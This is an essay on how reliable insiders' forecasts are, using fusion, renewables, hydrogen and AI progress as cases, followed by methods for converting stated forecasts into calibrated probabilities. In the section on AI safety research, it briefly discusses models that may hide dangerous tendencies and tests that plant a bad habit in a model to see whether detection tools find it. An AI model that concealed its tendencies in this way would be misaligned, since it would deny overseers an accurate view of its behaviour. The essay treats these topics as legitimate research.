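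Investors still put $465 million into Helion in June 2026, at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Proctor (2026) in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*. By September the company was "quietly hedging on its timeline", according to Neuhauser (2026) in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. A week later, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* that the round had grown despite the uncertainty over Microsoft's electricity.

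It is too early to judge whether Helion will meet its 2028 date. ITER's record is only a rough guide, because Helion has a different design and is a much smaller company that can build prototypes faster. But a date that becomes less firm with two years to go usually becomes less firm still. Helion also has a stronger reason to name an early date than the government planners of 1976 had, and those planners published late dates alongside their early ones.

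### Wind and solar costs

The wind experts made the opposite mistake. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 specialists to estimate the future levelised cost of wind power, which is the total cost of a wind farm spread over all the electricity it will ever produce. Their study, *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for their estimates and how uncertain they are.

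The typical expert expected the cost of wind power to fall by 24% to 30% between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. By 2019, five years into that sixteen-year period, it had already fallen by 28% to 36% onshore and by 28% to 49% offshore. Onshore costs fell by about 7% a year, compared with the roughly 2% a year the experts had expected.

The experts had also given a low-cost estimate, which they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that costs fell below this estimate, so the experts' ranges were too narrow as well as too high.

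The survey team can only guess at the reasons. Governments began to award contracts by auction, which forced developers to compete on price, and turbines grew faster than the experts had expected. Interest rates and steel prices also fell. The team had told the experts to ignore such changes, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing the falls, but adjusting for the falls closes only a small part of the gap.

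The most accurate experts tended to be more optimistic and less certain than the others. For offshore wind, the people the team had identified in advance as leading experts did better than the rest. Giving less weight to the most optimistic and best-known wind experts would therefore have made the forecasts less accurate. In the key-pressing study, by contrast, the least cited academics did best.

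The team ran the survey again in 2020 with 140 experts, who expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 group had predicted. This was mostly because they started from a lower figure, and they expected much the same percentage fall from there as the 2015 group had. They may have been right not to assume that the recent pace would last, because higher interest rates and material prices have since made many offshore wind farms more expensive.

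Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether a simple statistical model would have done better than the experts. They took six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and real costs, went back to earlier years, and used only the data available then to forecast the cost in 2019. Some of their models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

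$$C(Q) = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost after producing $Q_0$ units, $C(Q)$ is the cost after producing $Q$, and $b$ measures how fast costs fall. The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-b}$. With a learning rate of 15%, three doublings cut the cost by 39%, because $0.85^3$ is about 0.61. Other models assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

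The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer to it for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which quotes the researchers. But the models also tended to overestimate costs, and their middle forecasts were too high in five of the six cases.

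Wind shows why the models fell short too. Its long-run learning rate had been 10% to 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 the cost of onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling, which no extrapolation from the earlier data would have predicted. Meng and her colleagues do not conclude that models always beat experts, because six related technologies over at most ten years are a small sample.

The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy system models had overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how much of it people would build. The error seems to persist, because *Clean technology cost projections* still describes many forecasts for solar panels and batteries as too pessimistic.

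The 2015 wind experts presumably wanted governments to believe that wind power would soon be cheap, yet their forecasts were too pessimistic. We therefore can't tell from forecasters' incentives alone whether their forecasts will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Hydrogen plants

Producers make green hydrogen by using renewable electricity to split water in an electrolyser. Governments want it for steelmaking, shipping and other uses that are hard to run directly on electricity. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 projects worldwide that developers had said would open in 2023.

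By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts of new capacity for 2023. The announced total fell to 2.6 gigawatts in 2022 and to 1.0 by 2023. In the end, 0.3 gigawatts opened in 2023, or 7% of the 2021 total. The equivalent share for 2022 was 6%.

Even the 7% figure overstates how well the early announcements did, because most of the capacity that opened came from projects announced later. Of the capacity on the 2021 list, almost none opened on time, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the records. Projects without a final investment decision, the point at which the owners commit the money, never opened on time. Of the capacity that had an investment decision or was already under construction in 2022, only 8% opened on schedule the next year.

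Odenweller and Ueckerdt left open whether the results were exceptional, because the pandemic and Europe's energy crisis disrupted supplies in those years. Newer figures suggest they were not. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, an update by Ueckerdt, reports that developers delivered 4% of the capacity they had announced only a year earlier (0.5 of 12.5 gigawatts).

Yet the same update reports that total capacity has grown by more than 50% a year for five years. That is more than a sevenfold increase, which would count as a great success in most industries. Extending the growth trend alone would have given a much better forecast than adding up the announcements.

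Hydrogen developers can offer the same defence as the fusion planners, since many projects depended on subsidies and on customers who never signed. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building everything announced for 2030 would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies unless governments also put a price on carbon, which is far more than governments have offered. But a press release for a hydrogen plant normally gives one date, whereas the fusion planners gave a different date for each budget. Many of these announcements are probably better read as goals, or as bids for subsidies, than as forecasts.

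### Repeated units and one-off machines

A likely reason for the opposite errors is how people build these technologies. A solar manufacturer makes millions of nearly identical panels. It can try a cheaper process on one batch and use it on the next, a mistake spoils only a small part of production, and forecasters can extend the trend in past prices. ITER's builders are making one machine, so a cracked pipe can hold up everything, and they have no earlier ITERs to learn from. Fusion also includes steps that nobody knew how to do when forecasters set the dates, and a cost trend is little help in predicting when someone will work them out.

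*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) provides better evidence for the first half of this claim. In it, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting rules on past data for 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Meng and her colleagues' models also forecast lower costs in 2030 for the more modular technologies, which manufacturers assemble from standard parts.

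Ordinary nuclear power, which splits atoms, helps to separate the two parts of the explanation because its physics has been settled for decades, but each plant is still huge and partly built to order. Gambhir et al. (2021) found that past forecasts overestimated how far its costs would fall, and *The structure of technological learning* notes that reactor costs have risen in many places, with South Korea an exception. Size and custom building therefore seem to be enough to make forecasts too optimistic, even without unsolved science. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly, which suggests that repetition helps even when the units are enormous.

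Hydrogen falls between the two groups, which fits the explanation. Factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site.

All this is still thin support, partly because the forecasts were of different kinds. The wind experts estimated the cost of something that already worked, while the fusion scientists predicted the date of something that had never happened. Some of the contrast remains if we compare only costs, since NIF cost three times its first estimate and wind power cost far less than estimated. But hydrogen developers missed nearly all their dates even though their technology was partly modular, so dates may be harder to predict than costs, whatever people are building.

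These are also closer to two independent cases than five. NIF, ITER and the 1976 plan share much of the same physics and the same kind of government funding, while wind and solar benefited from the same subsidies and low interest rates in the same years. Even if the explanation were worthless and each of the two groups had been equally likely to err in either direction, the pattern it predicts would have appeared one time in four.

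Hindsight also affects which cases people study, as it did in the lists of experts' pessimistic forecasts. People study solar panels and wind turbines, which have already become cheap. A fair test would take a list of technologies drawn up in, say, 1990, sort them by how modular they were, and only then look up what happened to each.

The explanation has nonetheless passed one practical test. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each site needs its own design. Experts are asked about these because they judge them reliably, whereas they estimate future costs badly. The method then takes the learning rate from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to gather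 heat, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. All three had been on the market for years, so the method has not yet been shown to work for a technology like fusion, where nobody has sold a first unit.

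## How AI researchers have forecast their own field

AI researchers have erred in both directions, as energy researchers did. In the past few years, AI models have improved faster than most of them expected. But researchers also overestimated how much the models of early 2025 would help programmers. In 2023, OpenAI set a four-year target for safety research, then broke up the team responsible for it within a year. Anyone judging a forecast about AI safety has to decide which of these cases it most resembles.

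### Early predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from older predictions that had already failed.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake, and both researchers accept this. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded how each person reached a prediction. In that column, "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert repeating what experts had said. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted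 as both experts and non-experts.

Armstrong then repeated the comparison with people grouped by their work. Among those working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. This is what we would expect if hopeful people choose to work on AGI, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The comparison also doesn't show whether the AGI researchers were wrong.

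### Progress on tests

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In 2025 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the first 38 questions to come due.

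Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same general improvement in language models caused all of them.

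The experts were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast was that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. So the AI experts may have been more accurate about AI more because they were hopeful about a field that happened to do well than because they knew more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

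Forecasts made as late as 2025 were still mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

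Todd's own forecasts were among those that were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most forecasters expected, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

He gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Four doublings take a model from 2% to 32%, but someone expecting four gains of two percentage points would have forecast only 10%.

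Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. A year later, experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

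Todd's ranking has the same weakness as the survey of cancer researchers. The most optimistic forecasters scored best in his ranking because nearly everything arrived early, just as the most pessimistic scored best in the cancer survey because every experiment failed. The ranking is also informal, and we can't tell from a year and a half of unusually fast progress whether company leaders understood AI better than the superforecasters or would have been just as optimistic in a slow year.

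One group of enthusiasts did well on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI, forecast where things would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
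|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
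| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had already announced o3, which scored 24%, and some participants knew this. The benchmark forecasts were still good overall, too high in one case and too low in two. The forecasters did worse outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

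The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from April 20 to May 11. One question asked about the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that it can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

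The panel's long-range views have changed much less. Over nine months, the experts raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-point scale where electricity would be an 8. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't prove that these dates are too late, because someone can expect high scores and still doubt that they lead to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions had no consistent view about long-range risks. In the panel's next survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts answered questions about catastrophes that might kill a tenth of the world's population, and nobody can score those answers yet.

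### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Famous forecasts have a worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, four of them as misses. The one hit was the forecast of the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

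Five forecasts chosen for being attention-grabbing are a poor sample, but the site's verdicts needn't contradict Todd's, because a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the site and as nearly right for him. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 is listed as a miss. By July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, was taking for granted in an analysis of Anthropic that people now write very little code by hand. Amodei was not far off if he meant code at leading AI companies, but further off if he meant all the world's code. The forecast about radiologists is a worse miss, because it depended on hospitals changing how they work, much as Collins's forecasts for genomics depended on ordinary doctors.

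The best test of whether insiders overrate AI is an experiment by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task.

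The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR had also described the study to 54 machine learning experts and 34 economics experts, who predicted savings of 38% and 39% respectively. The economists had no special stake in AI and were just as wrong, so professional loyalty probably doesn't explain the error.

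As with the students and their theses, the forecasts still carried information. The time programmers expected a task to take correlated at about 0.6 with the time it took, with or without AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down. Halving the saving they forecast, as Vivalt advises for social programmes, would still have left a predicted saving of 12%.

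Becker and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work. None of this would apply to a beginner or a small new project, and the researchers warned that better models might soon change the result.

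That seems to have happened. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had returned from the first study (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

The true savings are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much faster programmers had become.

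The original forecast of a 24% time saving was therefore badly wrong for early 2025 but may have been about right a year later. A company that bought AI tools because of it would have lost time at first and then probably gained some.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running an experiment, but the first trial is a reason to distrust their answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results could both be true. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

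### The Superalignment target

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It said it was optimistic but could not guarantee success. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

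Nobody can score OpenAI's goal as a failed forecast, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and OpenAI gave no probability. We also can't tell from the episode whether the team could have done the work. Like the fusion plan of 1976, the goal depended on resources. But Congress controlled the money for fusion, whereas OpenAI had set both the target and the budget, so it should also have forecast whether it would keep its own commitment.

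An outsider hearing the announcement should therefore have considered how likely the team was to exist in 2027 and how likely its research was to work. If a company has a 20% chance each year of ending or gutting such a project, the chance that the project lasts four years is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If the team then has an even chance of success, its overall chance is about 20%. The chance for the whole field is higher, because researchers who leave one company can continue at another, as Leike did at Anthropic.

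### Whether safety research will speed up too

If AI has repeatedly improved faster than experts expected, perhaps optimists about AI safety deserve more trust than optimists about fusion or gene-based drugs. The main argument for this is that AI tools now speed up research. OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on the same idea, since its first step was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

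Kwa's analysis gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so he used a standard economic model in which

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of time researchers used to spend writing it, and $U$ is the increase in what each researcher achieves. If they spent half their time coding, $U$ is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. After considering that AI may write longer code than necessary, or code that nobody needs, Kwa settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with him.

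The gain is smaller for research that involves less coding. A safety researcher who used to spend a fifth of her time on code would achieve $8^{0.2}$, or about 1.5, times as much if AI helped with nothing else. Even so, work that would have taken eight years at the old pace would take a little over five, so a forecast that was three years too hopeful when she made it could turn out to be right. But a listener should first ask whether she had already counted on help from AI, to avoid adding the same speed-up twice.

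The argument against carrying the optimism over is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. Math problems with known answers and software with automatic tests provide a huge number of these checks. No similar check exists for whether a model is hiding a dangerous tendency, since that is what the researchers are trying to find out.

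*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones. METR's first trial showed signs of this gap. When METR let AI agents attempt some similar tasks alone, the agents often got the main function working but left out documentation or important tests. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its own speed-up was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Even METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applied to well-specified tasks.

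Nearly all the forecasts that proved too low were also about tasks of this kind, such as FrontierMath, the Olympiad and software problems. Those forecasts are a natural reference class for predictions that AI will soon pass a new test, but a much worse one for predictions that researchers will soon understand what a model is capable of hiding.

Optimists can reply that sceptics have made a similar distinction before. Todd had expected AI to do much better on problems with known answers than on ones that needed a new idea, and the gap in mathematics closed within about a year. The revenue figures also suggest that customers find AI useful for far more than passing tests. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line even if nobody knew beforehand whether the claim was true. Showing that a model is safe involves predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and there is no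 agreed list of steps to check.

Some safety research can be checked. For example, researchers can secretly train a bad habit into a model and count how often a tool finds it. AI could improve such tools quickly, and an insider's forecast that one of them will work soon deserves more belief than a forecast that safety as a whole will be solved soon. But a tool that finds planted habits might not find one that arose by itself.

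Faster safety research might not make anyone safer, because AI also speeds up the work that makes models more powerful. Suppose that in 2026, at the old pace, dangerous models and a reliable way of checking them are both six years away. If AI triples the pace of work on more powerful models and raises the pace of work on the check by half, the dangerous models arrive in 2028 and the check in 2030. A safety researcher who had forecast the check for 2032 would have been too pessimistic, but the check would still arrive two years after the dangerous models.

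## How to turn a stated forecast into a probability

The record of past forecasts shows how insiders tend to err, but a funder who reads that a lab-grown kidney will arrive by 2034 still needs a probability. One way to get it is to start with the share of comparable forecasts that came true, then raise or lower it according to how informative the insider's statement is. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which forecasts are comparable.

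### From a base rate to a probability

The first step is to rewrite the forecast as a checkable event, such as "a regulator approves a lab-grown kidney for transplant by the end of 2034". The next is to choose a reference class and count how often comparable events happened in it. This gives a base rate, for example 20%.

The last step is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

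$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{base-rate odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The posterior odds are the odds after hearing the forecast. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the insider's statement is if the event will happen than if it won't. If laboratory heads predict success before 90% of successes and before 60% of failures, the ratio is 1.5. If they predict success every time, the ratio is 1, and another such prediction should not change the odds. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

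In their survey of investigators forecasting their own clinical trials, Benjamin and colleagues report how often each event happened when the investigator had given it more than a 50% chance.

| Event | All trials | Trials given more than 50% | Likelihood ratio | A 20% base rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 43.3% | 56% | 1.67 | 29% |
| Full recruitment | 42.7% | 48% | 1.24 | 24% |
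| Finishing on time | 13.4% | 14% | 1.05 | 21% |

The odds of a positive result were 0.56/0.44 (1.27) after a hopeful forecast and 0.433/0.567 (0.76) across all trials, a ratio of 1.67. The comparison uses all trials, not just those with less hopeful investigators, because the base rate also covers every case.

If the base rate is 20%, an investigator's optimism that something will work should raise the probability to about 29%, and optimism about when it will be finished should hardly raise it at all. A forecast of a kidney by 2034 combines both claims. To raise the probability from 20% to 70%, investigators would have to be more than nine times as likely to make the forecast when it will come true as when it won't.

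These ratios are only an illustration. The first comes from 104 trials, and given sampling error the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.3, which would raise a probability of 20% to between 23% and 36%. It is also the same for a forecast of 55% as for one of 95%. For a forecast in a newspaper, the ratio is probably closer to 1, because reporters favour hopeful scientists.

An insider's optimism is easy to count twice. If the reference class is earlier laboratory heads who named a date, they were all optimistic too, so the base rate already reflects how often such optimism proved right. A listener should then adjust only for differences between this forecast and the earlier ones, such as an experiment that none of the earlier heads had done.

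Some evidence supports combining the two views. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a study that took its starting probabilities from a reference class and updated them with a model of the particular project. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either the class or the model alone, though the study used simulated decisions.

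### Recalibrating and averaging

A forecaster who has made many forecasts leaves a record that shows how to correct the next one. The usual correction is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ is the corrected one. The slope $a$ is below 1 for a forecaster whose numbers are too extreme and above 1 for one who is too timid, as the intelligence analysts were. The intercept $b$ moves every forecast up or down.

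Suppose the kidney researcher's record gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.69. Her corrected odds are then half the square root of her stated odds. If she says 90%, her stated odds are 9, the square root is 3, and half of that is 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Her 50% becomes 33%, and her 20% stays at 20%. Her confident forecasts therefore need a large discount, but her doubtful ones can be believed.

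The recalibration's intercept depends on the success rate in the record used to fit it. If a researcher's record consists of routine experiments, about half of which work, her recalibrated forecast for a breakthrough will be far too high. Applying a likelihood ratio to a recalibrated forecast as well would count her optimism twice.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that multiplying the odds by a ratio for each insider's forecast is correct only if the forecasts are independent once the outcome is fixed. Five hopeful forecasts with a ratio of 1.67 each would raise a base rate of 20% to 76%, which is far too high if all five insiders had read the same encouraging paper. Each insider's stated probability also already includes a base rate, so adding their log-odds counts that base rate several times.

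Averaging is safer, but the result depends on whether you average probabilities or log-odds. Suppose one researcher gives the kidney a 50% chance, and another, who thinks she has found a fatal obstacle, gives it 2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 26%, while averaging the log-odds gives 12.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to understand logarithmic pooling. It gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, which improves the estimate if the obstacle is real but makes it worse if the second researcher is overconfident. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate each person's forecast first where their record allows it.

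Averaging forecasts from different forecasters can add information that recalibrating a single forecaster can't. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested this with AI models as forecasters. It recalibrated each model by fitting a slope and an intercept on one set of questions, then scored the model on another set. The best recalibrated model did as well as the best averaged pair in only two of 16 comparisons. For human forecasters, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to those who have been accurate before.

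An average of insiders' forecasts still contains any optimism they share. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well their field's interventions work and how often its published findings replicate. Some forecasting teams push an average towards 0% or 100%, reasoning that each person has only part of the evidence. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that this makes the forecast less accurate when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. The cancer researchers gave a successful replication an average chance of 75%, and all five experiments failed. Doubling the log-odds of that average would have moved it further from the result, to 90%.

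### Correcting the date

A listener may care more about when to expect a kidney than about the chance of one by 2034. Reference class forecasting, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed for construction projects, corrects a planned cost or date using the overruns of similar past projects. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Britain made it the standard way to adjust transport cost estimates in 2004, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

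*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, measures project delays as a percentage of the time planned when the owners decided to build. It uses a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's.

| Type of project | Number of projects | Half were late by no more than | Four-fifths were late by no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
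| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Road | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |

If growing a kidney ran as late as railway projects do, an eight-year plan made in 2026 would have a 50% chance of finishing within 9.6 years, by about 2036, and an 80% chance of finishing within 12.9 years, by about 2039. A patient who wants a best guess should use 2036, and a hospital that would lose a lot by preparing too early should use 2039.

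The typical delay can be a poor guide to the risk. At least half of the IT projects finished on time, but a fifth took more than 58% longer than planned. The consultancy had expected estimates to improve as planning advanced, but the typical overrun stayed the same and only the worst delays shrank. Four-fifths of rail projects overran by no more than 78% against estimates made at an earlier planning stage, and by no more than 61% against estimates made at the decision to build. Nobody knows how to grow a kidney, so a forecast about growing one comes at an earlier stage than any of these estimates, and its worst delays are probably longer.

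These figures cover only finished projects, and many research projects are never finished. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells how Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues planned a textbook that they expected to take about two years. When Kahneman asked a colleague who knew of similar books, the colleague said that none he could recall had taken less than seven years and about 40% were never finished. The group carried on as before, and the book took eight years.

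For research, the chance of success by a date is the chance of ever succeeding multiplied by the chance that a successful project is finished by then. Suppose 40% of efforts like the kidney project ever succeed, and the successful ones have the same pattern of delays as rail projects. About four in ten rail projects finished on time, so the chance of a kidney by 2034 is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. It rises to 20% by 2036 and 32% by 2039. Allowing for delays but not failure would have given 50% and 80% for those two years.

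Most of the tests reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues support reference class forecasting. It improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, and was most useful before the design was finished. But a study of Icelandic roads found no urgent need for it because existing estimates were already good, and a study of a large Danish public project found that it did not improve the estimates. Nearly all of this evidence concerns construction costs, and one paper in the review found no statistically validated tests outside engineering.

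Correcting for optimism can also do harm. In a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed, the correction would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. A funder who discounts every hopeful scientist will likewise turn down some who were right. Once insiders know that funders add 20% to every schedule, they can name an earlier date to offset it. Several papers in the review warn that project sponsors could understate costs for the same reason.

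### If a breakthrough is unique

The head of the kidney laboratory might object that nobody has ever grown a working kidney, so there are no similar cases to count. She might add that sceptics and enthusiasts can always find a class of cases with a success rate extreme enough to support their view.

People who run projects often believe that theirs has no precedent, and they are usually wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was from one to ten. For each of the 59 projects that scored seven or more, the researchers found a similar project in the same organisation or industry. One manager in the Czech Republic gave the top rating to installing a standard software package that his company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

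Each extra point on the scale went with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an overrun of 76% or more was 37% for projects rated ten and 1% for those rated one. The researchers think managers who see their project as unique don't learn from others. But they asked for the ratings after the projects had ended, so some managers may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The ratings also had no clear relationship with delays, which are more relevant to a forecast of a kidney by 2034.

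A loose comparison can still be useful. When Sweden needed to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power stations, hardly anyone had dismantled one before. Consultants had estimated a smaller risk of cost overruns than the record showed for roads and railways. A Swedish official thought this made no sense, since people had been building roads for centuries. He proposed using the risk for transport projects as a minimum, and Sweden adopted the idea.

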